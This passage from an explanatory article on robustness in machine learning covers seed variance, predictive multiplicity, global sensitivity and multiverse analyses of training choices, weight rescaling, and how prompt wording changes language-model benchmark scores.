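Later medical studies report similar effects. *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi* describes a network that detects the parasite that causes Chagas disease in smartphone pictures of blood smears. Its accuracy ranged from 82.6% to 89.5% across five seeds, with a mean of 85.9%. The main results table shows the best seed, but the researchers use the mean as their estimate of expected performance. *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit* compares two systems that outline brain tumours. On African scans from outside the training data, changing the seed of one component affected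 the outline of the tumour core as much as switching systems did. For the whole tumour, the seed mattered far less than the choice of system.

### Patients on whom equally good models disagree

A stable average can hide changes for individuals. Equally accurate models can give the same person different predictions, which is called predictive multiplicity. Researchers call the set of equally good models a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) traces this use of the name to the statistician Leo Breiman, who described the effect in 2001.

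Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured how often retrained networks disagree on a diagnosis in five medical tasks. On each task, they trained 50 networks of each of four designs, and the 50 differed only in the initial weights of the last layer. They called an image unstable if the 50 networks did not all give it the same diagnosis. The share of unstable images ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound.

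The 50% figure counts every image on which at least one of the 50 networks disagrees with the others, so training more networks can only raise it. Two randomly chosen networks from the same ultrasound group agreed on average on 89.4% of the images. This average is more informative than the worst case for a patient who will be diagnosed by only one network. A hospital that wants to find every doubtful diagnosis may prefer the stricter count.

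Frohnapfel and colleagues want developers to report such disagreement for each person, as a conflict ratio that users could check before relying on the system's answer. They argue that the European Union's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to report accuracy for specific persons as well as for whole datasets, though no court has yet tested their reading of the law. They also argue that high overall accuracy is of little help to someone on whom the models conflict.

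### How much worse may an equally good model be?

Any figure for predictive multiplicity depends on which models count as equally good. Suppose ten patients have blood-marker values of 1, 2, ..., 10. Those with values 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10 are sick, and the rest are healthy. A model calls a patient sick if the marker is at least some whole number t. The best cut-offs are t = 5, which misclassifies only the patient with value 6, and t = 7, which misclassifies only the patient with value 5.

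The next table shows what happens when the analyst also admits models with more errors than the best ones.

| Extra errors allowed | Cut-offs admitted | Patients with conflicting diagnoses | Average disagreement between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 and 7 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 4 to 8 | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 3 to 9 | 60% | 27% |
| 3 | 2 to 10 | 80% | 33% |

The data and the method stay the same, but the share of patients with conflicting diagnoses rises from 20% to 80%. Average disagreement rises much less. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) similarly argues that when many good models predict reoffending, their predictions may overlap so much that multiplicity is far less severe than a worst-case analysis suggests.

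The accuracy margin plays the same role for models as the radius does for inputs. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, gives a general definition in which two models are equivalent if they differ by no more than a set threshold on every performance measure the analyst has chosen. Equivalent models show multiplicity if they differ by more than another threshold on the behaviour of interest. One measure in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) uses both a set of equivalent models and a neighbourhood of inputs. It is the average share of models that disagree with a reference model's answer for a patient when the patient's data also vary slightly.

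Lockfisch and colleagues replaced a fixed margin with a statistical one. They computed a 95% confidence interval for each network's error rate and treated two networks as equivalent if their intervals overlapped. By this rule, 998 of their 1,000 main networks were equivalent to the best one in the same group. But the width of the interval depends on the number of test images. The ultrasound test set had only 156, so a network with 15 errors and one with 33 counted as equivalent. The blood-cell test set had 3,421, which brought the margin below one percentage point. Collecting more test images would therefore shrink the set of equivalent models, even without retraining.

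They also tried McNemar's test, which considers only the images that one of two networks gets right and the other gets wrong. On abdominal scans, the intervals had excluded just 2 of 50 networks of one design. By this test, the best network was indistinguishable on the test set from only 6 of the other 49.

The two methods can disagree because McNemar's test takes into account which errors the networks share. Suppose two networks make 40 and 60 errors on 1,000 images, so that their confidence intervals overlap. If the second network repeats all 40 errors of the first and adds 20, McNemar's test finds a clear difference between them. If they have no errors in common, the exact version of the test does not (p = 0.057). So for the same difference in accuracy, networks that disagree on more patients are more likely to count as equivalent.

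*The Role of Hyperparameters in Predictive Multiplicity* (Cavus, Woźnica and Biecek, 2025) also leaves out the margin. It compares models with default settings to models with other settings on 21 datasets. The largest share of predictions that changed averaged 61.5% for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and 4.4% for a method that copies the labels of the nearest known cases.

These figures include settings that nobody would use. One of XGBoost's penalties ran up to 1,024, although performance already fell above 1. The nearest-neighbour method had only one setting, which ran from 1 to 30, so the comparison partly reflects the ranges that the researchers searched. They also found that, on some datasets, models with the same performance differed considerably in their predictions, which is more relevant to multiplicity. They varied settings in pairs too, a first step towards studying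 several factors together.

### Larger networks and votes

The more accurate two networks are, the less often they can disagree. According to an earlier theoretical result, two networks trained with different seeds should disagree about as often as each is wrong, provided the networks' combined confidence matches how often they are right. In the ultrasound group above, the average error was 11.5% and the disagreement was 10.6%. The match was poorer for one design on retinal scans, where the error was 8.6% and the disagreement was 4.1%.

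Lockfisch and colleagues tested whether larger networks help by comparing two versions of the same design, with 5.3 and 19.5 million adjustable numbers.

| Task | Accuracy, smaller network | Accuracy, larger network | Change in share of stable images (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 99.0% | 99.1% | −0.6 |
| Abdominal scans | 95.2% | 95.9% | −0.6 |
| Retinal scans | 86.7% | 91.1% | +9.9 |
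| Chest X-rays | 83.0% | 82.8% | +0.1 |
| Breast ultrasound | 84.7% | 89.1% | +12.8 |

A larger network improved stability where it clearly improved accuracy, and made little difference elsewhere. Even for the X-rays, where the total number of unstable images hardly changed, 5.2% of the images switched between stable and unstable. A hospital that upgrades its network may therefore have about as many doubtful cases as before, but different ones.

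Using several networks together is a more direct remedy. In the same study, groups of two, five or ten networks gave a diagnosis only if they were unanimous, and otherwise left the case to a doctor. This usually made the diagnoses more stable and more accurate, but left some patients without a diagnosis from the networks. For two of the four designs, however, agreement between groups of ten on breast ultrasound fell from about 90% to 87% or 88%, although the measure counts a case as a disagreement if one group gives a diagnosis and the other abstains.

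Some X-rays got the same incorrect diagnosis from every network, so no vote among those networks can reveal the error. D'Amour reports that when networks differ widely on a stress test, their average can do worse than the best single network. He compares this to averaging contradictory causal explanations, which rarely gives the right one.

### Labels that could have come out otherwise

Fixing the seed does not remove the effect of chance on the training data. If a patient had a 20% risk of developing cancer within five years, the record shows only whether the cancer occurred. If chance had gone differently, some patients would have had different labels, and the same training procedure would have produced a different model.

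George, Needell and Ustun (2025), in *Observational Multiplicity*, define a person's regret as the variance of the predicted probability when the labels are redrawn in this way. In a simple case, n patients share the same features and the same true risk p, and no other patients affect their prediction. For logistic regression, a standard method of predicting probabilities, the regret is then approximately

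p(1 − p) / n

With a risk of 20% and 50 such patients, the regret is 0.0032, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points. With 5,000 patients, the standard deviation is 0.57 points. Patients from small groups therefore get more arbitrary predictions, even if the model is right about the group on average.

Each patient's outcome can be observed only once, so George and colleagues estimate regret by simulation. They train a model, use its predicted probabilities to draw new labels, train again and repeat. The method depends on the model it is meant to assess, so a model that predicts only 0% or 100% would always reproduce its own labels and get an estimated regret of zero. In a test based on breast-cancer records, where the researchers set the true probabilities, the estimates for a single patient varied widely from one starting set of labels to another.

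They also applied the method to 13 million American home loans, predicting which borrowers would fall 30 days behind on their payments. For 98% of the loans, the regret was below 0.0001, which corresponds to a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. The maximum regret was 0.022, a standard deviation of about 15 points. High regret was more common among borrowers who had fallen behind.

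George and colleagues treat two models as equally justified if the same procedure produced them. They use no accuracy margin, so this holds even when one model scores worse on its own training data. They reason that a developer who trusted the procedure with one set of labels would have trusted it with the other.

### When are two datasets close?

Developers also change data on purpose, for example when they fill in missing values. In *Data as a Lever*, Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2026) call two datasets of the same size k-neighbouring if they differ in exactly k records. The idea comes from differential privacy, which limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person.

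For k = 1, they prove that the harder of two neighbouring datasets has at most as many conflicting predictions as the easier one, provided that the same error limit applies to both. Here, "harder" means that all good models find the record that differs at least as hard as the one it replaces. Every model that passes on the harder dataset then also passes on the easier one. Earlier studies had found more conflict in harder tasks, but they used a separate limit for each task.

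The ten patients show how both can be true. If we replace the record of patient 6, who is healthy despite a fairly high marker, with that of a healthy patient whose marker is 1, the cut-off of 5 no longer makes any errors. The table gives the share of the original ten patients with conflicting diagnoses.

| Rule for admitting a model | Original data (harder) | One record replaced (easier) |
|---|---|---|
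| At most one error | 20% | 30% |
| At most one error more than the best model | 40% | 30% |

Replacing one record raises multiplicity under the first rule, which sets a fixed limit, and lowers it under the second. Ganesh and colleagues defend the fixed limit, arguing that the standard for a good model depends on the task and should not change when a developer cleans the data. A developer who picks the best available model and those that perform nearly as well is using the second rule.

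The proof extends to many changed records only under strong assumptions, so the researchers also ran experiments. On census data used to predict income, the choice of method for filling in missing values moved the share of people with conflicting predictions from 14% to 24%.

Counting changed records doesn't measure how much each record changes. Ganesh and colleagues suggest L1 or L2 distances for future work. One can also compare distributions, meaning how often each value occurs. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of values. Ganesh and colleagues use it to measure how far the two classes within a dataset overlap, but it can also compare two datasets. Optimal transport, introduced above for images, measures how far values have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

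In a dataset of 1,000 blood-pressure readings, all whole numbers, a nurse might type 300 instead of 120 for one patient, for example, or a new device might add 0.1 to every reading.

| Change | Records changed | Total variation | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading rises from 120 to 300 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.18 |
| Every reading rises by 0.1 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 |

By the first two measures, the typing error is tiny and the new device changes the dataset as much as possible, since no new reading equals an old one. Under optimal transport, the new device makes the smaller change. Neither ranking shows how a retrained model will behave. A decision tree may be unaffected by the typing error because it only checks whether a reading exceeds some cut-off. A linear model can shift noticeably to fit a single extreme value.

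## Comparing training methods: varying many design choices together

Retraining with a new seed changes one factor. A researcher who compares two training methods also chooses many other factors, such as the learning rate, the dataset and the batch size (the number of training examples processed before each weight update). The claim that one method beats another is robust over these factors only if it also holds for other reasonable combinations of them.

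### Changing one factor at a time

In the usual check, the researcher starts from a baseline setting, moves one factor to its lowest and highest values, and returns it to the baseline before changing the next. With ten factors this takes only 21 runs, and every change in the result has an obvious cause. But all the runs lie on a few lines through the baseline, so the method is local. It describes what happens around one setting, much as local robustness describes what happens around one input.

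Andrea Saltelli and Paola Annoni gave a geometric argument against varying one factor at a time in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). If every factor is scaled so that its range has length 1, the possible settings form a cube with the baseline at its centre. Changing one factor moves the setting at most 0.5 from the centre, so every run lies in the largest ball that fits inside the cube. The table shows the fraction of the cube's volume inside this ball and the fraction inside the smallest convex shape containing all the runs.

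| Factors | Ball | Smallest convex shape |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 50% |
| 3 | 52% | 17% |
| 5 | 16% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 0.00003% |

This is the high-dimensional effect from the spheres example. A random combination of ten factors typically lies about 0.91 from the centre, far outside the ball.

The percentages can mislead, however, because a finite number of runs has no volume wherever the researcher places them. The method depends on whether runs near the centre lines can predict the result in a corner of the cube. They can if the effects of the factors simply add up, since the change at the corner is then the sum of the single changes. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, accept the method only for models proven to be linear, and few people can prove this about neural network training.

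The practice is common in other sciences, although estimates vary. According to UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), about 96% of the analyses published in 2014 did not combine changes. The published version of the review by Saltelli and colleagues gives 42% for a sample of highly cited papers. They suggest that the method persists because modellers trust their baseline, find single changes easy to interpret, and know that a program is more likely to crash when many inputs change at once. A full analysis may also produce an inconveniently wide range of results.

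### An effect that no single change reveals

Suppose that two factors, x₁ and x₂, each range from −1 to 1, and that the result is

f = x₁ × x₂

With the baseline at zero, changing either x₁ or x₂ alone always gives 0. A researcher who tested only these changes would conclude that neither factor matters, although the result is 1 when both factors are 1 and −1 when one is −1 and the other is 1. If the baseline had been (0.5, 0.5), changing x₁ alone would have moved the result from −0.5 to 0.5.

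A global sensitivity analysis varies all the factors together and divides the variance of the result among them. Sobol' indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', are the best-known way to do this. Puy, Becker and colleagues (2022), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, define two for each factor. If y is the result and the factors vary independently, the first-order index of factor i is

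Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y)

To calculate it, fix xᵢ at some value, average the result over all the other factors, and see how much this average varies as xᵢ changes. The total index is

Tᵢ = E[Var(y | all factors except xᵢ)] / Var(y)

To compute the total index of a factor xᵢ, we fix every other factor, measure how much the result varies with xᵢ, and average over the settings of the other factors. The total index includes all interactions that involve xᵢ.

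For the product f = x₁x₂, the average of f at any fixed x₁ is x₁ times the average of x₂, which is 0. This average doesn't vary with x₁, so S₁ = 0. At a fixed x₂, the variance of f is x₂²/3, because a factor spread evenly from −1 to 1 has a variance of 1/3. The average of x₂² is also 1/3, so the variance of f at a fixed x₂ averages 1/9. The total variance of f is also 1/9, so T₁ = 1. By symmetry, S₂ = 0 and T₂ = 1. All the variation comes from the interaction, which the first-order index leaves out even though it is a global measure.

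One of the formulas that Puy and colleagues compare estimates the total index, Tᵢ, from changes to one factor at a time. The researcher picks many random baselines, changes only factor i at each one, and averages the squared change in the result. Half of this average, divided by Var(y), estimates Tᵢ. Single changes are therefore informative if the researcher repeats them across the whole space.

Estimating both indices for k factors takes N × (k + 2) runs, where N is the number of random baselines (Tarantola, 2010, *Sensitivity Analysis as an ingredient of modelling*). That many runs is hard to manage when each one trains a network: ten factors and 512 baselines require training 6,144 networks.

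Both indices are shares of the variation, so they don't show how much the result varies. Saltelli and colleagues distinguish sensitivity analysis, which identifies the factors that cause the variation, from uncertainty analysis, which measures how large it is. Judging whether a training method is robust is mainly a matter of uncertainty analysis. If the method is not robust, the indices help to find the design choices responsible.

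### A multiverse of training runs

In *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022) brought this kind of study from psychology to machine learning. Psychologists had re-examined a claim that women's political preferences depend on their menstrual cycle and relationship status. They listed the reasonable alternatives for each decision in the analysis, such as who counts as "single", and repeated the analysis for every combination, calling the set of combinations a multiverse. They found that the effect depended heavily on these decisions.

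Training a network for every combination is impossible when factors such as the learning rate are continuous. Bell and colleagues therefore use a surrogate, a cheap statistical model that predicts the outcome of training at settings nobody has tried. Theirs is a Gaussian process, which bases each prediction on the results at nearby settings and also gives its uncertainty. The procedure has four steps:

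1. Choose the factors, their ranges and the outcome to measure.
2. Train networks at settings spread evenly through this space and fit the surrogate to the results.
3. Pick the next settings so that their results should reduce the surrogate's total uncertainty as much as possible, then train and fit again.
4. Stop once the evidence for or against an interaction is clear, and estimate the Sobol' indices from the surrogate.

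The usual hyperparameter search concentrates on settings likely to give high accuracy. In a small test with a breast-cancer classifier and two hyperparameters, such a search seemed to show a single region of good settings. Exploration with the same number of runs showed that this region was part of a long plateau, along which one hyperparameter could take any value if the other changed with it.

The first case study concerns optimisers, the algorithms that update a network's weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how the error changes with that weight. Adam, a popular alternative, divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. An earlier paper found that SGD with momentum, which also uses past gradients, gave better results than Adam. Two replications then removed the advantage by tuning a small constant in Adam's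 formula that prevents division by zero.

Bell and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 at 96 settings of the learning rate and this constant, and measured the difference in accuracy between SGD and Adam. SGD was more accurate over a wide range of learning rates above 0.001. Adam was more accurate below 0.001 and apparently also at the highest rates, where the surrogate's predictions were less certain. The conclusion therefore changed from "SGD is better" to "it depends on the learning rate", while the constant seemed to have almost no effect.

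In their second case study, Bell and colleagues examined reports that networks trained with large batches do worse on new data. They varied the learning rate and the batch size (from 16 to 8,192) across three network designs and three image datasets. Individually, the learning rate and the batch size correlated only weakly with test accuracy (0.08 and −0.2), but accuracy did not fall as long as the learning rate increased along with the batch size. A researcher who increased only the batch size would see accuracy fall and might blame large batches. After accounting for the learning rate, they found no consistent evidence that large batches are worse.

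The table gives the indices from both studies.

| Study | Factor | First-order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisers | Learning rate | 0.990 | 0.996 |
| Optimisers | Adam's constant | −0.004 | 0.008 |
| Batch size | Learning rate | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Batch size | Batch size | 0.02 | 0.15 |

A share of variance cannot be negative, so −0.004 is an estimation error around zero. In the second study, the gap between the first-order and total indices suggests an interaction, but the total indices have standard deviations of 0.11. Bell and colleagues also compared how well surrogates with and without an interaction explained the data. For the optimisers, the evidence favoured no interaction by 2,635 to 1. For batch size, it favoured an interaction by only about 1.7 to 1, or 2.9 to 1 without the third dataset.

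No network trained on that dataset, a reduced version of ImageNet, exceeded 1% accuracy on new images. This failure is probably why the choice of dataset had a first-order index of 0.83, which left little variance for the learning rate and batch size to explain. The researchers discarded 124 of 224 runs because training failed or stayed below 99% accuracy on the training images. The conclusion about large batches therefore rests on 78 runs with two closely related datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained only one network per setting, so they could not separate the effect of a setting from the effect of the random seed.

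### Dividing the credit for interactions

When factors interact, the total indices count the same variance more than once, so in the product example they add up to 2. Aung, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Which Hyperparameters Matter?*, avoid this with Shapley effects, which come from a method in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. For each group of hyperparameters, they calculate the share of variance that fixing the whole group would explain. They then add hyperparameters one at a time, record how much each raises this share, and average over all possible orders.

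Fixing only one factor explains none of the variance in x₁ × x₂, but fixing both explains all of it. The Shapley calculation therefore assigns all of the variance to whichever factor is added second. Each factor comes second in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley effect of 0.5. Shapley effects always add up to 1.

Aung and colleagues applied the method to three networks and trained each at every combination on a coarse grid.

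| Task | Hyperparameters | Combinations | Accuracy found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the motion of two masses on springs | 7 | 288 | near 0% to 99% |
| Classifying CIFAR-100 photographs | 8 | 384 | up to about 50% |
| Predicting income from census data | 7 | 288 | about 83% to 86% |

The researchers conclude that a hyperparameter could be important for one task and nearly irrelevant for another. A developer therefore cannot use the results of one study to decide which choices to leave out of a study on a different task.

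For the income task, the Shapley effects were spread fairly evenly over most hyperparameters. These effects add up to 1 whether accuracy varies by three points or by ninety, so their even spread does not show that the task is not very sensitive to the hyperparameters, as Aung and colleagues suggest. The narrow range of accuracy is better evidence for that. With a tolerance of five points, the income network would be robust over this grid and the spring network would not, whichever hyperparameter ranked first.

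The grid had only two values for most hyperparameters, such as learning rates of 0.001 and 0.0001, and each combination was run once. Aung and colleagues estimated the variances by drawing 10,000 random samples from their tables of results, but this adds no information about settings between the grid values. They acknowledge that the results depend on the search space and the values chosen within it.

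### 960 ways to analyse politicians' language

Training a model is often one step in a study. In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) reran an analysis of how German politicians present themselves in speeches, posts and interviews. The original study used a language model to detect "communion", a concern for others and for cooperation. That study found more communion among politicians from parties on the economic and cultural left.

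Linde and colleagues varied the classifier and its settings, the training data, the sentence sampling method and the final statistical test, which gave 960 combinations. Most estimates had the same sign as the original. The choice of classifier explained part of the variation. When they sampled 300 sentences from each party, most intervals for the estimated effect included zero. That sample had only 2,100 sentences, compared with 15,000 in the original, so part of the change may be due to having less data.

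One classifier failed completely in 36 of the combinations, and one language model never classified more than half of the sentences in any combination. Failures were more common for some parties than for others, so leaving out the unclassified sentences could bias the comparison. A study that reports only its final, working setup would not show these failures.

In another case, Linde and colleagues reanalysed a study of friendships in primary-school classes. One hypothesis was that children who are similarly helpful are more likely to spend time together. The original researchers measured similarity by the absolute difference between two children's helpfulness scores. With this measure, 41 of 162 combinations gave an interval that excluded zero, compared with 6 when the squared difference was used. No other decision that Linde and colleagues varied mattered as much for this hypothesis.

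The distance and its square rank the pairs of children in the same order. In a robustness test with a fixed neighbourhood, squaring the distance would change nothing as long as the analyst also squared the radius. The friendship model, however, multiplies the distance by a coefficient. Increasing a difference from 10 to 20 points doubles the distance but raises its square from 100 to 400, so the choice of measure determines how quickly the chance of friendship falls in the model.

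### What counts as the same conclusion

The share of combinations that support a finding depends on how strictly the analyst defines support. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes AI agents rerunning published studies with 1,755 combinations of decisions in total. For one study, 95% of 176 combinations gave an effect in the published direction, but only 3% gave a statistically significant effect in that direction. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) uses a stricter standard, counting a full replication only if all four outcomes match the original. Of 3,072 combinations, 6 met this standard, and about a third reversed at least one of the original trends.

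The share also depends on how many variants of each decision the analyst lists. Of the 960 combinations for the politicians, 384 use a support vector machine as the classifier, because Linde and colleagues varied four yes/no settings for it. Holding one of these settings fixed, such as whether to reduce words to their stems, would cut the 384 combinations to 192 and lower this classifier's share from 40% to 25%. Counting the combinations gives each one the same weight, which amounts to choosing a probability distribution over them.

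Linde and colleagues describe how adding many nearly identical alternatives to an analysis can produce false confidence. For example, an analyst with a billion observations could run the analysis a million times, leaving out a different near-average observation each time, and get almost the same result. Adding many poor alternatives can instead make a sound finding look fragile. Linde and colleagues recommend pooling only equally justified alternatives and having independent experts check the list before anyone runs the analyses.

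Such a check can change the conclusion. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) revisits three well-known multiverse analyses and keeps only the combinations that fit a causal explanation someone is prepared to defend. One finding still looked fragile. In a second analysis, the instability came from combinations that no such explanation supported. In the third, the restriction reversed the conclusion that the finding was fragile.

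### Ranges and scales

Before calculating a Sobol' index, the analyst must choose a range and a distribution for every factor. Tarantola calculates the indices for y = 4x₁² + 3x₂ with both factors uniformly distributed between −0.5 and 0.5. The table adds a wider range for x₁, and a different range for the product example.

| Result | Ranges | First-order index of x₁ | First-order index of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
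| 4x₁² + 3x₂ | both −0.5 to 0.5 | 11% | 89% |
| 4x₁² + 3x₂ | x₁ from −1 to 1, x₂ as before | 65% | 35% |
| x₁ × x₂ | both −1 to 1 | 0% | 0% |
| x₁ × x₂ | both 0 to 1 | 43% | 43% |

The formulas stay the same, but the wider range reverses the ranking of the factors, and moving the range of the product removes most of its interaction. The number of grid values also matters. If x₁ could only be −0.5 or 0.5, 4x₁² would always be 1, and x₁ would seem to have no effect on the first result.

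Learning rates also require a choice between a linear and a logarithmic scale. On a linear scale from 0.0001 to 1, 90% of evenly spread values lie above 0.1 and only 0.09% lie below 0.001. On a logarithmic scale, a quarter lie below 0.001. Suppose a network loses 10 points of accuracy when the learning rate is below 0.001, and 2 points when the developer omits a preparation step, which happens in half of the runs. The learning rate then accounts for 95% of the variance in accuracy on the logarithmic scale and 8% on the linear one.

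The logarithmic scale is usually more sensible, because doubling a learning rate has a similar effect on training at 0.001 and at 0.1. But that doesn't settle where the range should end. In the optimiser study, Adam's constant went no higher than 0.0001. With a steady gradient of 0.001, a constant of that size shortens Adam's steps by about 9%, whereas 0.01 would shorten them by about 91%. A wider range might therefore have given the constant a larger index.

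The study compared SGD and Adam at equal learning rates, but the same learning rate can produce very different step sizes in the two optimisers. With a steady gradient of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.01, SGD with the study's momentum setting moves a weight by about 0.0001 per step, while Adam moves it by about 0.01. A researcher could instead compare each optimiser at its own best learning rate, which would answer a different question.

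An interaction can also depend on how the analyst defines the factors. Let u and v be the logarithms of the learning rate and the batch size, both rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and suppose that the loss of accuracy is (u − v)². Each factor then has a first-order index of 1/7 and a total index of 6/7, so most of the variance comes from the interaction. If the analyst varies u − v and the batch size instead, the first-order index of u − v is 1 and there is no interaction. The new factor is a rescaled version of the ratio between learning rate and batch size, which many researchers keep constant when they increase the batch size.

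Bell and colleagues defend ranges by arguing that choosing limits for each factor is more principled than choosing single values and makes the assumptions visible, so others can criticise the limits or add factors. *The Sensitivity of Variational Bayesian Neural Network Performance to Hyperparameters* (2025) describes the same requirement for its indices, which weight settings by their assumed probability. That probability is hard to interpret for hyperparameters, because developers choose values such as the learning rate deliberately. The probability could describe which values developers commonly use or which they could reasonably use, and these may differ.

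The surrogate contains a metric of its own. Bell and colleagues' Gaussian process treats two settings x and x′ as similar if the distance

√(((x₁ − x′₁)/ℓ₁)² + ((x₂ − x′₂)/ℓ₂)² + ...)

is small. The program fits the lengths ℓ₁, ℓ₂, ... to the results, so a factor that hardly affects accuracy gets a large length and contributes little. This avoids having to decide in advance how much learning rate is worth how much batch size. But the distance fits one outcome. Two settings that are close because they give the same accuracy could be far apart in training time or in their errors on a minority.

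Datasets and network designs have no numerical distance between them, so Bell and colleagues estimated how similar the results were from one to another. They found the two CIFAR datasets very similar and the reduced ImageNet dissimilar to both, though that difference may be due more to the failed training than to the photographs.

### Distance between weights

Two trained networks can compute exactly the same function even if their weights are very different. The L2 distance between their weights is the most obvious way for a developer to check whether they are nearly the same, but it can therefore be badly misleading.

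A single ReLU might receive 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.3 and pass its output on with a weight of 1. Multiplying the incoming weights and the bias (the constant −0.3) by 10 multiplies the ReLU's input, and therefore its output, by 10. Dividing the outgoing weight by 10 cancels this change at every input. At (0.50, 0.30), for example, the result is 0.4 × 1 before the changes and 4 × 0.1 after them.

| Version | Incoming weights and bias | Outgoing weight | L2 distance from original | Output at (0.50, 0.30) |
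|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, −1, −0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Rescaled | 20, −10, −3 | 0.1 | 20.3 | 0.4 |
| Sign changed | 2, −1, −0.3 | −1 | 2 | −0.4 |

The version that behaves identically is ten times as far from the original as the one that gives the opposite answer. Rescaling by 1,000 instead of 10 would put the version that behaves identically about 2,250 away from the original. Tobler and colleagues used the same kind of rescaling, with factors of two, to expose the faulty robustness certifier described earlier.

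A neighbourhood of weights has the same problem. If an error adds 0.1 to the outgoing weight, the output of the original rises by 10%, but the output of the rescaled version doubles. With a fixed radius, one version could pass a test of robustness to weight errors and the other fail, even though both give the same outputs before the error. Some researchers have tried to explain the weakness of large-batch training by sharpness, meaning how quickly the model's error rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Bell and colleagues describe the evidence for this as inconclusive. Rescaling can change any measure of sharpness that uses a fixed L2 radius, even though it does not affect accuracy on new data.

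Further training by SGD would change the rescaled version differently from the original, because its ReLU outputs 4 instead of 0.4, which makes the gradient for the outgoing weight ten times as large. Whether the two count as the same network therefore depends on whether the developer has finished training. It also depends on which errors can occur. A chip that stores each weight with a relative error of 1% affects both versions equally, but a fixed error of 0.01 per weight affects them differently.

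A developer can avoid these problems by comparing the networks' behavior, counting how often their answers differ on a set of inputs. Rescaling doesn't affect this distance, but the choice of inputs does, as D'Amour and colleagues' stress tests illustrate.

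## A prompt to a language model: neighbourhoods without an obvious distance

A change to a sentence has no natural size, unlike a change to a learning rate, which has one even if analysts disagree about the scale. The table compares the question "Is the drug safe for children?" with three variants, using edit distance. This is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another, here counted in words.

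| Variant | Distance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Is the durg safe for children? | 1 | same |
| Is the drug unsafe for children? | 1 | reversed |
| Can kids take this medicine without harm? | 7 | same |

Counting characters does not separate the first two variants either, because both are at distance 2. Any neighbourhood that includes the paraphrase therefore also includes the reversed question. Pixel distance similarly put a 7 closer to a 1 than a slightly shifted copy of that 1. A series of single-character edits can also turn any text into any other, so by the chain argument, a model that gives more than one answer must change its answer after at least one such edit.

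Researchers use several kinds of neighbourhood for text, and each rests on an assumption that sometimes fails.

| Neighbourhood | Assumption | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Texts within a few edits | Small edits leave the meaning alone | "safe" becomes "unsafe" |
| Replacements from a list of synonyms | Synonyms are interchangeable in any context | "cold feet" becomes "chilly feet" |
| Texts with nearby embeddings | The network that computes the embeddings arranges texts by meaning | "safe" and "unsafe" occur in similar sentences, so their embeddings can be close |
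| A language model's paraphrases | The model keeps the meaning and writes as users do | The model tidies up a clumsy question and makes it easier |
| Changes of formatting only | Capitals, spaces and punctuation carry no meaning | "US" becomes "us", or a Python program loses its indentation |

### Who decides that the meaning is the same

A language model often determines which prompts count as neighbours. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) used one to replace words with synonyms in three test sets, instructing it to preserve the meaning and any technical terms. One question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The model changed the correct answer from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory, to "Ladder of necessities".

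On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, 23 models lost an average of 7.7 percentage points after the synonym changes and 1.6 after changes to sentence structure. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface word patterns than on an abstract grasp of language. However, synonym changes that damaged technical terms could explain part of the loss, and these would confuse a student too.

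Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) checked their variants more systematically in *Brittlebench*. They count a change as harmless if the expected answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to answer it. A language model judged 100 examples of each kind of change in each test set. For the riskiest kinds, such as typos and deleted function words, three experts also labelled 35 examples each. The question kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of the judged cases. An error rate of 0.2% is too low to explain losses of several points. However, the criterion only suits questions with a known answer. In a request for a condolence letter, for example, a change of tone might matter a great deal.

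### Has the effect of formatting shrunk?

In the best-known measurement, from 2024, Sclar and colleagues varied only details such as separators, capitals and spaces. Performance differed by up to 76 points on some tasks, according to *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025). *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that another 2024 study compared differently worded prompts and found a 45-point gap between the best and the worst for Llama-2-70B-chat. These are extreme cases from models that are now several generations old.

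Romanou and colleagues tested newer models on six multiple-choice test sets. For each kind of change, they took the variant that lowered a model's score most and averaged the loss, in percentage points, over the test sets. In the table, padding means extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt, and added context means, for example, a persona or an emotional phrase.

| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
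|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
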